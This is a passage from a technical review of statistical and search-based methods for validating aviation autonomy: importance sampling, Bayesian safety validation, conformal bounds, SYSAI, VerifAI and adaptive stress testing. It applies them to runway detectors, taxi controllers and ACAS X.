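$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\int I(\mathbf{x})\,\frac{p(\mathbf{x})^2}{q(\mathbf{x})}\,d\mathbf{x} - P^2\right), \qquad q^*(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{I(\mathbf{x})\,p(\mathbf{x})}{P}$$

The ideal proposal $q^*$ is the operational distribution restricted to the failures, and it gives an estimate with zero variance. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) proves that a single run drawn from $q^*$ would give the exact answer, because every draw fails and has weight $P$, the failure probability. Writing down $q^*$ requires knowing $P$ and all the failures, so practical methods try to approximate it.

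A bad approximation can be worse than random sampling, and the tester may not notice. Suppose the detector in the example also fails below 1.5 degrees. About one approach in 740 is that shallow, so the true failure probability is $1.4 \times 10^{-3}$. The bell curve centred on 5 degrees almost never produces such an angle, so the 450 runs would still give an estimate of $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, less than a fortieth of the true value, with a calculated error of 10%.

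Collision-avoidance engineers already use importance sampling. Katz and colleagues describe a version, the cross-entropy method, that adapts the proposal distribution over several rounds of simulated encounters. It needs a graded result, such as the smallest distance between the two aircraft, to shift the distribution towards the encounters that came closest to failing. A runway detector that either finds the runway or doesn't gives only a pass or fail result.

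### Bayesian safety validation

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for estimating the failure probability of systems with yes-or-no results. SYSAI and adaptive stress testing, by contrast, mainly map or find failures. The method runs the system under a few conditions, fits a surrogate model to the results, uses the model to choose the next conditions, and repeats.

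The surrogate is a Gaussian process. It predicts the value at an untested point by combining the values at the tested points, and it also gives a standard deviation, which is small near the tests and grows away from them:

$$\mu(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{k}(\mathbf{x})^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{z}, \qquad \sigma^2(\mathbf{x}) = k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}) - \mathbf{k}(\mathbf{x})^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}(\mathbf{x})$$

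Here $\mathbf{z}$ lists the results so far, $K$ contains the assumed correlation between every pair of tests, and $\mathbf{k}(\mathbf{x})$ contains the correlation between $\mathbf{x}$ and each test. Moss and colleagues assume the correlation decays exponentially with distance. The formula for $\sigma^2$ does not include $\mathbf{z}$, so the standard deviation depends only on where the tests were and does not increase when results are surprising.

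A process fitted directly to zeros and ones could predict a failure probability below 0 or above 1. The method therefore replaces each 0 with a small number $\varepsilon$ and each 1 with $1-\varepsilon$, then converts the resulting value $y$ into a logit, $z = \ln\frac{y}{1-y}$, which can be any number. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a failure becomes 4.6 and a success −4.6. After fitting, the logistic function converts the predicted logit back into a probability $\hat f(\mathbf{x})$.

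For example, if distance is the only input and the network detects the runway at 1 nautical mile but misses it at 3, the surrogate's failure probability is 50% at 2 miles, by symmetry. At 2.5 miles, with the paper's correlation length of 0.9, it is 89%. A test at 2 miles would move the 50% boundary to 2.5 miles if the network detected the runway, or to 1.5 miles if it missed. Far from all tests, the logit returns to zero, a 50% chance of failure, because the method has no information there.

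In every round, three rules each choose one test.

*Exploration* picks the point with the largest uncertainty, favouring conditions that are common in operation:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \arg\max_{\mathbf{x}}\; \hat\sigma(\mathbf{x})\,p(\mathbf{x})^{1/(\alpha t)}$$

Here $t$ is the round number and $\alpha$ is a constant. As $t$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the search concentrates less on common conditions, so it eventually covers the whole range.

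*Boundary refinement* replaces $\hat\sigma$ in this formula with $\hat f(1-\hat f) + 0.1\,\hat\sigma$. The product $\hat f(1-\hat f)$ is largest where the surrogate gives a 50% chance of failure, which concentrates the tests along the edge of the predicted failure region.

*Failure sampling* draws a point from the operational distribution, restricted to conditions where $\hat f + 0.1\,\hat\sigma$ is at least 0.5. This restricted distribution is the ideal proposal $q^*$ with the surrogate's predictions in place of the unknown failures. If the surrogate predicts no failures, the rule draws from $\hat f + 0.1\,\hat\sigma$ instead.

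The tester runs the system at the three points and refits the surrogate to all the results. Refitting inverts a matrix with one row per test, so doubling the number of tests makes refitting take about eight times as long.

For a deterministic system, which always gives the same result under the same conditions, the final step does not use the real runs directly. The tester lays a grid of 500 × 500 points over the two inputs, sets $\hat g = 1$ wherever the surrogate gives at least a 50% chance of failure and $\hat g = 0$ elsewhere, and computes

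$$\hat P = \frac{\sum_j p(\mathbf{x}_j)\,\hat g(\mathbf{x}_j)}{\sum_j p(\mathbf{x}_j)}$$

As Moss and colleagues note, this is formally a special case of importance sampling. But the weights apply to 250,000 predictions of the surrogate, so the estimate is guaranteed to be right on average only for the surrogate's failure probability, not the system's. The method gives no confidence interval for this estimate.

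For a stochastic system, where the same conditions may lead to different results, the method weights the real results instead:

$$\hat P = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(\mathbf{x}_i)}{q(\mathbf{x}_i)}$$

This estimate comes with a 99% confidence interval. For this estimate, the exploration and boundary rules must draw points at random instead of taking the maximum, because calculating the weights requires a known probability $q$ for each test.

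### Results on problems with known answers

Moss and colleagues first tried the method on three artificial problems, each with two inputs and a known failure probability. They compared its choice of 999 tests with four fixed schemes, including an even grid and uniform random points. All five used the same surrogate and final calculation, and differed only in how they chose the tests.

| Shape of the failure region | Relative error, four fixed schemes | Relative error, Bayesian safety validation |
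|---|---|---|
| One region, modelled on the runway detector's | 26% to 58% | 0.7% |
| Two separate squares | 17% to 27% | 0.7% |
| Three separate rounded regions | 0.3% to 10% | 0.1% |

The fixed schemes estimated the failure probability poorly on the first problem, even though each surrogate agreed with the true system on at least 99% of the input range. The surrogates' mistakes lay along the edge of the failure region, and in this problem the operational distribution puts almost all of the failure probability near one part of that edge. A surrogate's overall accuracy is therefore no evidence that it estimates the probability of a rare event well.

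In a separate comparison on three problems, random sampling and an adaptive form of importance sampling had 252,500 runs each. Random sampling could not produce an estimate for the first problem. Bayesian safety validation's estimates settled within 1,000 runs on all three problems, and in closer to 100 on the first two.

The team then removed rules one at a time on the two-squares problem, with 90 runs and five repetitions. All three rules together gave an average error of 3.6%. Boundary refinement alone had an error of 94%, because it can use all 90 runs on the edge of one square and never find the other. Failure sampling alone had an error of 22%. Exploration alone had an error of 4.4%, almost as good as the full method, and with only five repetitions the difference may well be due to chance. The other two rules help more clearly with finding failures. They raised the share of failing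 runs from 4% to 30%, and the most likely failure found was about eight times more likely under the operational distribution.

A test on a stochastic system used a simulated agent that has to work out its own position before stopping. In the rare-failure version, about 9% of the runs chosen by the method failed, compared with 0.041% of random runs. The random-run rate, which serves as the reference value, is based on only about 41 failures in 100,000 runs, so it has a relative error of about 16%.

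### The runway detector

The main case is Xwing's runway detector, tested on images from the flight simulator X-Plane. The two inputs were the glide slope, from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. Moss and colleagues modeled the operational distribution of the glide slope as a bell curve centered on 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. For the distance, they used half a bell curve that is highest at the runway, with a standard deviation of 1 nautical mile.

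In 999 runs over 333 rounds, the method found 571 failures in several separate regions. Its estimate of the failure probability settled at $5.8 \times 10^{-3}$ after just over 400 runs. Random sampling would have produced about 6 failures in 999 runs.

Six failures would have been enough to reject this detector, because they give a 95% lower bound of about $2.6 \times 10^{-3}$ on the failure probability, 26 times the $10^{-4}$ that Xwing's hazard table allows. About 17,000 random runs would have matched the usual target of 10% relative error. The network reads one image at a time, so at one second per image those runs would take about five hours. The advantage of having 571 failures is that they show the developers where the detector fails. The method would save far more runs on a detector with a failure probability close to $10^{-4}$, but Moss and colleagues did not have one to test.

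Such a detector would also need a more accurate surrogate. Near the most likely conditions, close to the runway on a 3-degree slope, a single cell of the 500 × 500 grid covers 0.012 degrees and 14 metres and has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-5}$. If the surrogate wrongly classifies two such cells as safe, the detector fails to meet its limit and the estimate does not show it. A thousand tests cannot check every cell, so the conclusion depends on failures forming regions large enough for the tests to hit. That is plausible for failures due to distance, since a distant runway covers few pixels, but less certain for neural networks in general, which can fail on one image and succeed on a nearly identical one.

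The result also covers only two inputs, though roll angle, time of day, weather and airport all change the image. Moss and colleagues say the method could include them, but a grid of 500 points per input would have 62.5 billion points with four inputs, so they suggest other proposal distributions for larger problems. They also stress that the estimate depends heavily on the operational distribution, which they chose by judgement and recommend learning from flight data. All of these failures occurred on X-Plane's simulated images, which may differ from a real camera's.

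### The number in Xwing's certification argument

Durand and colleagues base their certification argument for the landing system on this method. They report the same estimate, $5.8 \times 10^{-3}$, which is 58 times the required limit of $10^{-4}$ per approach. They present this as a deliberate example of a failed test, to show what an applicant could do next.

The estimate is the probability of failure on a single image at a random distance, while the requirement covers a whole approach, which produces hundreds of images. The failure probability per approach is higher than the estimate if one missed image counts as a failed approach, but it may be lower if the software can keep tracking despite a few missed images.

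One proposed remedy is to use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where Durand and colleagues say it would meet $10^{-4}$. They give no new estimate for this smaller range, but their distribution places 82% of the probability there. To meet the target, failures within 2 miles may have a total probability of at most $0.82 \times 10^{-4}$, so at least 98.6% of the original failure probability must lie beyond 2 miles. This is possible, because distant runways are hard to see, but it requires the surrogate to be right about the nearer range to within about one grid cell. The aircraft would also have to rely on satellite or radio guidance alone until it was 2 miles out, when it would be about 640 feet above the runway on a 3-degree slope.

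Another suggestion is for the certification team to help improve the network by telling the developers what kinds of conditions cause failures. The team would withhold the failing images so that the developers cannot train the network on them. The last suggestion is to check the surrogate against real flights. A crew would fly some of the test points and compare the results with the simulator's.

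The two papers' estimates agree to two digits, at $5.8 \times 10^{-3}$, which is puzzling because the analyses differ so much. Durand and colleagues say they stopped after 33 rounds, which would be 99 runs, whereas Moss and colleagues needed just over 400 runs before the estimate settled. Durand and colleagues also use a different operational distribution, with standard deviations of 0.3 degrees for the angle and 1.5 miles for the distance. Compared with the distribution Moss and colleagues use, this raises the share of conditions beyond 2 miles from about 5% to 18% and lowers the share more than a degree away from the normal slope from about 5% to 0.1%. The match could be a coincidence, but it seems likelier that one paper took the number from the other, or that "33" is a slip for 333. Neither paper explains the match, so the second figure is not an independent confirmation of the first.

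### Bounding the surrogate's error with conformal inference

Conformal inference can supply the missing error bound by measuring a surrogate's errors on runs it has not seen. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) applies it to simulated control systems. The paper scores each run by its margin $\rho$, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if the run violates it. For a system that keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground, the margin is the lowest altitude during the run.

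The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw conditions at random from the operational distribution and simulate each one.
2. Fit a surrogate $\hat\mu$ for the margin to half of the runs.
3. On the other $m$ runs, the calibration runs, compute the errors $|\rho - \hat\mu|$ and sort them.
4. Take the error $d$ at position $k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted chance of being wrong.

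For a new run drawn in the same way,

$$\Pr\left(\hat\mu - d \le \rho \le \hat\mu + d\right) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

This holds because, if the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ positions in the sorted list. It is therefore among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(m+1)$. With 50 calibration runs and $\epsilon = 0.05$, $k$ is 49 and $d$ is the second-largest error.

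The argument holds for any system and any surrogate, although a poor surrogate has larger errors and therefore a wider interval. The calibration runs and the new run must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The 999 tests in the runway study would not, because the three rules picked them for being uncertain or dangerous, so the tester would have to simulate a separate random sample for calibration.

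Fan and colleagues use the interval to divide the range of conditions into regions. If the smallest predicted margin in a region is above $d$, they label the region safe. If the largest is below $-d$, they label it unsafe. Otherwise they split the region and simulate again. With 95% intervals and 100 simulations per region, they analysed a simulated F-16 fighter under conventional controllers. In level flight, they labelled 67% of the range of starting altitudes and speeds safe from a stall.

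The results for the F-16's ground collision avoidance system were much weaker. The method labelled 96% of the range unsafe, which matched poorly with direct simulation of many points. Fan and colleagues explain that safe and unsafe conditions alternate irregularly there, so the surrogate needs more runs per region. In their experiments, they also labelled a region unsafe if it had reached the minimum size and contained a single failure, which makes the method more cautious.

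The 95% coverage behind the safe labels is an average over all the calibration sets that could have occurred. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the distribution for a single set. With 50 calibration runs and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the true coverage follows a Beta(49, 2) distribution. Its average is 96%, but there is a 28% chance that the coverage is below 95%, and a tester who wants to be 95% confident can only claim about 91%. Labelling makes this worse because a region passes more easily when its calibration set happens to contain small errors, so such sets will be overrepresented among the regions labelled safe.

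For rare failures, the main obstacle is the number of runs. For $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, $k$ exceeds $m$ with fewer than 9,999 calibration runs, and the only valid interval is then infinitely wide, although Fan and colleagues write that their method can provide the needed guarantee with any number of samples and trades accuracy only against the width of the interval. Even with 9,999 runs, there is a 37% chance that the true coverage falls short. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 29,960 runs, exactly as many as a plain test without failures. Unlike a plain test, the interval also shows how close the system came to failing, but it does not reduce the number of runs needed to demonstrate a failure probability of $10^{-4}$.

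### More inputs, and estimates that use the real runs

Work published since the runway study addresses two of its weaknesses, the final estimate's dependence on the surrogate and the small number of inputs. Renganathan and Booth address the first. They object to methods that use most of their simulation runs to build a surrogate and then need separate runs for the estimate. In their method, every run serves both purposes. A Gaussian process predicts where failures are likely, and a smooth curve fitted to these predictions becomes the proposal, the distribution from which new inputs are drawn. The final estimate weights the real simulation results, so a wrong surrogate makes it noisier but does not bias it. They aim to do this with hundreds of runs.

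Renganathan and Booth also mix the operational distribution into the proposal, so that every part of the range has some chance of being sampled. They prove that with enough runs the method will find every failure region and converge to the true probability. With a limited budget, the estimate can be correct on average but wrong in nearly every experiment. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs come from the operational distribution, and the surrogate has missed a region with a probability of $10^{-3}$. There is a 90% chance that none of the 100 runs lands in that region, which makes the estimate too low by $10^{-3}$. If one does, it has a weight of 10 and adds 0.01 to the estimate, ten times the region's true probability.

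*AK-MCS-C2* (Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot, 2026) adds conformal inference to a widely used surrogate method from structural engineering. That method fits a Gaussian process to the simulations and keeps running new ones near the failure boundary until every sampled point is at least two predicted standard deviations away from it. These standard deviations are only trustworthy if the Gaussian process models the system well, so *AK-MCS-C2* checks them against real errors. It leaves out one run at a time, predicts it from the others, and divides the error by the predicted standard deviation. The resulting intervals are wider where the surrogate is less accurate, and they lead to upper and lower bounds on the estimated failure probability. This approach needs no separate calibration runs, but it weakens the guarantee from $1-\epsilon$ to $1-2\epsilon$. The guarantee also assumes that the runs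 are exchangeable, which is hard to reconcile with choosing them near the boundary.

A general inequality limits what any such bound can achieve. A system fails either where the surrogate's interval includes failure or where the interval is wrong, so

$$P \le \Pr(\text{interval includes failure}) + \Pr(\text{interval is wrong})$$

With 95% intervals, the second term can be as large as 0.05, so the guaranteed upper bound on $P$ cannot be lower than 0.05. This bound is adequate for comparing designs, but not for showing that $P$ is below a limit of $10^{-4}$.

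More inputs make the failure region harder to cover. When Fan and colleagues split a region at a point, two inputs give four new regions, and ten would give 1,024. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2026) improves the surrogate only where the proposal currently concentrates its draws. On physical simulations with up to 100 inputs, its accuracy was comparable to that of adaptive importance sampling on the real model, with substantially fewer runs of that model. *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Cheng and Doostan, 2025) uses a faster, less accurate simulator to guide the proposal, and reports lower errors, especially when there are many inputs. This method needs the faster simulator's derivatives, but the slower simulator can remain a black box.

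The proposal also becomes harder to fit when there are many inputs. Describing how 100 inputs vary together takes 5,050 numbers, and a thousand runs are too few to determine them. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) therefore describes the proposal by a few main directions of variation. Conformal inference scales better because it reduces each run to a single error score. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) applies it to networks that label every pixel of an image, and obtains a box that contains the whole output for a stated share of random inputs. The number of calibration runs depends on that share, not on the number of pixels, but the box may be too wide to be useful.

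In a closed-loop simulation, a gust or a perception error can disturb a taxiing aircraft at every step, so a run of 100 steps with one disturbance each has 100 inputs. The run's importance weight is a product of 100 ratios. If each ratio is either 0.9 or 1.1, the product can lie anywhere between 0.00003 and 14,000, and a few runs can dominate the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) makes the proposal depend on the system's current state. The proposal can then, for example, increase the disturbances when the aircraft is far from the centreline and leave them unchanged when a small push would make no difference. On four simulated systems, this method gave more accurate estimates than random sampling and earlier forms of importance sampling.

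## How are the conditions that cause failure found and mapped?

A failure probability measures how often a system fails, but to fix the system, developers also need to know which conditions make it fail. Corso and colleagues distinguish falsification, which searches for any failure, from most-likely failure analysis, which searches for the failure with the highest probability under a model of the environment. Engineers have used three black-box tools to find failures in aircraft systems. SYSAI maps safe and unsafe conditions, VerifAI produces a table of scenarios and their results, and adaptive stress testing produces a sequence of events that ends in a failure.

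### How SYSAI maps the safety boundary

SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) is a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center. It sets the conditions of each run and gets back a pass or fail, a single number or a whole time series. When He and colleagues used it on Boeing's taxiing system, each run returned a single number, the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline. SYSAI can also analyse a network's internals, but these results use only inputs and outputs.

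SYSAI's surrogate model is a set of dynamic regression trees. A regression tree splits the range of conditions into boxes and fits a simple model, such as a constant, in each. One split might separate morning runs from afternoon runs, and another might divide the afternoon runs by cloud cover. When a new result arrives, the tree changes only near that result, for example by splitting one box in two. These local updates take less computation than refitting the Gaussian process used in Bayesian safety validation. SYSAI keeps many trees and gives more weight to those that predicted the new result well. The prediction is uncertain where the trees give different values.

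He and colleagues choose each new test with a rule that favors conditions near the estimated safety boundary, much like boundary refinement in Bayesian safety validation. Suppose the limit is 40 feet, and the surrogate predicts a greatest distance of 38 feet under one set of conditions and 10 feet under another, each with a standard deviation of 5 feet. The first run has about a 34% chance of exceeding the limit and the second has almost none, so the first is the more useful test. The map therefore becomes more detailed near the boundary than elsewhere.

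SYSAI then fits geometric shapes to the boundary, which gives engineers a few simple descriptions of it. Many other tools describe safe conditions as a separate range for each input, which works poorly when the inputs interact. For example, an aircraft that starts 5 m left of the centreline can recover more easily if it points right than if it points left. The safe combinations of position and heading therefore form a slanted region. Separate ranges would form a rectangle, which would either include unsafe combinations or leave out safe ones.

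### Camera faults, dirt and the wing's shadow

He and colleagues simulated camera faults in X-Plane. Each run started from the same position and heading and lasted 1,500 steps, with one image per step. They varied brightness and contrast on scales from 0 to 1, where a contrast setting of 1 meant a uniformly grey image. The system was very sensitive to both. The boundary between good and bad settings was curved, so separate limits on brightness and contrast would not describe that boundary well. Most failed runs veered left and ended on the grass.

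A black-box search records only the outcome of each run, so someone still has to investigate the cause of a failure. In one run marked as a failure, the aircraft never moved because the engine had run out of fuel, a problem unrelated to the network.

To imitate dirt or an insect on the lens, the team moved a black square around the image. With a size setting of 10 pixels, the square made little difference in most places but drastically reduced performance near the horizon and near the front wheel. A test with one patch in one place could easily miss these sensitive areas.

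An earlier SYSAI experiment varied the time of day in clear weather and counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet of the centreline. The success rate was high from about 9 am, when the training images were taken, until 1 pm. It was lower earlier in the morning, when the images are darker, and fell sharply after 1 pm, when the wing's shadow falls on the runway. He and colleagues attribute the sharp drop to the shadow, but the timing alone doesn't prove this because the angle of the light also changes.

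### Scenarios written in Scenic

Fremont and colleagues tested the shadow explanation on a similar system. Their toolkit, VerifAI, generates tests from a short program written in Scenic, a language for describing scenes and how likely each one is. Each run of the program produces a specific scene for the simulator. VerifAI can choose each scene's parameters at random or based on earlier results.

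The Berkeley researchers' program varied the aircraft's sideways position, its distance along the runway, its heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. All times between 6 am and 6 pm were equally likely, and two-thirds of the scenes had no rain. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline, up to 2,000 m along the runway and up to 30 degrees off course. Each run lasted 30 seconds. Boeing did not tell the researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in those images.

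VerifAI scores each run by a margin called robustness, much as Fan and colleagues do for the F-16. For the rule "always stay within 1.5 m", an aircraft that strays 4 m from the line scores −2.5. The score distinguishes a slight violation from a complete loss of control, and a guided search can minimise it.

The random search of over 4,000 runs was enough to reveal several patterns. The system consistently failed in the early morning. It also veered completely off when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway. The airport map shows another runway crossing there, and in the simulated images the crossing hides both the centreline and the edge markings.

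The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am the system performed much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it performed better under the clouds. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow appears in the image shortly after noon and is much fainter in cloudy weather. They ran new tests with no clouds and a fixed starting position, once with X-Plane's shadow rendering on and once with it off. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared without shadows. This is much stronger evidence than the drop after 1 pm, because only the shadows changed between the two runs.

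They also repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. All of these runs met the requirement, so the steering controller was not at fault. A tyre mark on the runway had a negligible effect, even though the system follows painted lines, and they dropped it from the search.

### What retraining fixed

Fremont and colleagues then trained new networks on images generated by Scenic programs, keeping the number of images the same as before.

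| Training images | Runs that met the centreline rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the search program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes from the same program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from covering the whole range of conditions. The first two retrained networks performed consistently throughout the day, but evenly spread scenes did not solve the problem at the runway crossing. With extra images from that area, the aircraft rarely left the runway there, although it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline, and performance on the rest of the runway became worse. The difference between runway departure rates of 0.6% and 0.5% means little, since in 4,000 runs it would be 24 departures against 20.

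Adding discovered failures to an existing training set worked less well. The team continued training the network that had an 82% success rate, using 20% more images. Its success rate rose to 85% with ordinary scenes, stayed at 82% with scenes from a learned distribution of failures, and fell to 73% with scenes of the crossing alone. A search can therefore find a weakness without providing the right training data to fix it.

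The same program generated the training and test scenes for the first two retrained networks. Their results therefore show how well they handle new scenes of that kind on that runway, but not how well they would perform at another airport. Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

### The most likely way to fail

Some failures are easy to find but are of little use to a designer. For example, if an intruder dives at another aircraft at the last moment, no collision-avoidance system can prevent the collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Disturbances are random events outside the system, such as gusts or another pilot's turns.

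They treat the search as reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns which actions bring more of it. Here each action is a disturbance, and the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed reward of zero or more, $d$ measures how far the run was from failing, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability, or for continuous quantities the probability density, of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sum is higher for more likely sequences. Three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each give a sum of −6.9, while three with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001 give −9.4. If both sequences lead to a failure, the search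 ranks the one with three moderate disturbances above the one with a single extreme disturbance.

The reward for a failure, $R_E$, has to be much higher than $-d$, the penalty for a run that misses failure by a distance $d$. Suppose $R_E$ is zero and the log probabilities of the disturbances in a failing run add up to −40, giving it a score of −40. A run without a failure scores higher, at −15, if its disturbances are more likely, adding up to −10, and it misses failure by $d = 5$. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) avoids this by subtracting a further large constant, such as 10,000, from the score of every run that ends without a failure.

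Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used by game-playing programs. The search builds a tree whose branches are the disturbances it has tried. At each point it either adds a new random disturbance or follows the existing branch with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

$Q$ is the average total reward that followed disturbance $x$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to this point, and $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the search chose $x$ there. The second term is large for disturbances the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new point, it finishes the run with random disturbances and uses the result to update the averages along the path.

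The search chooses the seed of the random-number generator at each step. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state. This mattered for ACAS X because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplied the prototypes as compiled programs with a hidden internal state.

### Near collisions with ACAS X prototypes

The prototypes were early versions of ACAS Xa, which gives pilots of large aircraft advisories to climb, descend or level off. These versions chose advisories from an optimised table and contained no neural network. The results therefore show how well the search works on a real safety-critical system, but they are not evidence about the neural networks later used to compress such tables.

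Lee and colleagues took the starting positions for two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of US radar data. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots obeyed every advisory, waiting five seconds to respond to the first and three seconds for later ones. The search controlled how the pilots flew when not following an advisory. It ran 2,000 simulations per encounter and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters.

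In several of these, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after the first advisory but before the pilots reacted, so the aircraft told to climb was below the other and climbed towards it. Other cases involved fast turns, sudden vertical manoeuvres, or pilots who first moved in the opposite direction to the advisory. Lee and colleagues consider many of these cases very rare in real operations. They consider some rarer than their model suggests, because the simulation left out the effect of the traffic alert that real pilots receive before the first advisory.

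With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. The most useful discovery was a rare coordination failure. The aircraft exchange messages in pairs to set which one climbs and which one descends. In the failure, all three received conflicting messages and then the same vertical instruction, so they drew closer horizontally without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

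A second version of the method compares two systems by running both with the same seeds and rewarding a failure in one and a safe outcome in the other. In 10 of 2,700 starting encounters, it found cases where ACAS X failed but its rule-based predecessor, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), did not. A search for the reverse found cases in 22 of them. In some of the cases where only ACAS X failed, it alerted too late for aircraft that were climbing or descending fast. Earlier alerts would make these encounters safer but would also increase the number of unnecessary alerts.

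### Stress-testing an image-based taxi controller

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* applies the method to the small taxiing network that takes 8 × 16-pixel images. In 400 random simulations, the aircraft always ended within about 1 m of the centreline. By the formula for tests without a failure, this gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.75% on the probability of ending farther away. The researchers then searched for image changes that would push the aircraft more than 10 m off the line.

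A search that chose 128 pixel changes every second would be enormous, so the researchers had it choose one number per step, the largest change allowed to any pixel. For each limit, a proof tool called Marabou used the network's weights to find the image change that turned the aircraft furthest left or right. The search treats the simulator as a black box, but the complete method is partly white-box because Marabou needs the weights. Access to the weights made the search more effective. When the researchers replaced Marabou with the best of 5,000 random image changes, which took about the same computing time, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m.

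With Marabou, changes of up to 2.7% of the brightness range did not lead to a failure, but changes of 2.8% did after 26 steps. At 3.5%, pushing the aircraft constantly in one direction was not enough, but the search found a sequence that steered it right and then sharply left, taking it off the taxiway after 21 steps. The images suggested that the network was easiest to fool when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. The researchers repeated the sequence from different starting points, and only the runs that crossed in a gap reached the edge.

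The likelihoods in the paper imply that these changes have a standard deviation of 1%. The 2.8% failure would then need a change of 2.8 standard deviations in a chosen direction 26 times in a row, which has a probability below $10^{-67}$. This calculation assumes that the changes are independent from one second to the next, but a patch of dirt stays on the lens for the whole run. A lasting fault could be far more common, so the weakness between the dashes deserves more attention than such a low probability would justify.

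The results also show that the search can miss the most likely failure. With two permitted changes, 3.5% in either direction, tree search found a failure with a log-likelihood of −148. With six permitted changes, including the same two, the most likely failure it found had a log-likelihood of −250, even though the likelier one was still available. Koren and colleagues warn of this problem, which they call local convergence.

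### Applications in 2025 and 2026

According to Katz and colleagues, researchers had extended adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, self-driving cars and large language models by 2025. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to maritime systems. It again uses an adversary that chooses disturbances and a reward that favours likely failures, and it cites the collision-avoidance work as a notable precedent.

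*PASS* (2026) presents a simulator for camera-based landings in very low visibility. Testers can change the light, the weather, the runway's appearance or objects blocking the view while keeping the aircraft on the same path, so they can isolate causes, as Fremont and colleagues did when they switched off the shadows. Testers can also introduce specific faults, such as a miscalibrated camera or a stored runway position that no longer matches the picture. A failure search could use both kinds of change as inputs.

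### When a search finds nothing

A guided search that finds no failure gives no confidence bound, because it chooses its tests based on earlier results. The search for ACAS X failures found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues say it is uncertain whether these encounters contained none or the search missed them. They also compared tree search with plain random sampling on 100 encounters, giving both the same computing time. Random sampling found no near collisions, while tree search found more as the time increased.

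A search without failures is better evidence if it covered the conditions well. Corso and colleagues describe ways to measure this. One places a grid of $n$ points over the conditions and finds the distance $d_j$ from each grid point to the nearest test:

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\min(d_j, \delta)}{\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the spacing of the grid. Coverage is 1 if every grid point has a test and 0 if every grid point is at least $\delta$ from the nearest test. Another measure uses the region whose share of the tests differs most from its share of the total volume. A tester can also stop when further tests barely increase the coverage.

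High coverage rules out large untested gaps, but a failure region can be smaller than the gaps that remain. With six inputs, 4,000 tests are about as dense as a grid with four values per input. The tests still revealed the runway crossing because it caused failures at a particular distance almost regardless of the other five inputs. A failure that occurs only when each of the six inputs lies within a particular tenth of its range occupies a millionth of the input space, and 4,000 uniformly random tests have a 99.6% chance of missing it.

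### From a map to a probability

A map of failures doesn't show how often the aircraft meets each condition. In VerifAI's tests, starting points near the runway crossing, between 1,350 and 1,500 m, make up 7.5% of the 2,000 m range. If the aircraft always fails there and nowhere else, the map is the same however the aircraft is used, but the failure probability is not. It is 7.5% when starting points are spread evenly over the range, and 100% when the aircraft taxis the full length of the runway, because it then passes the crossing every time.

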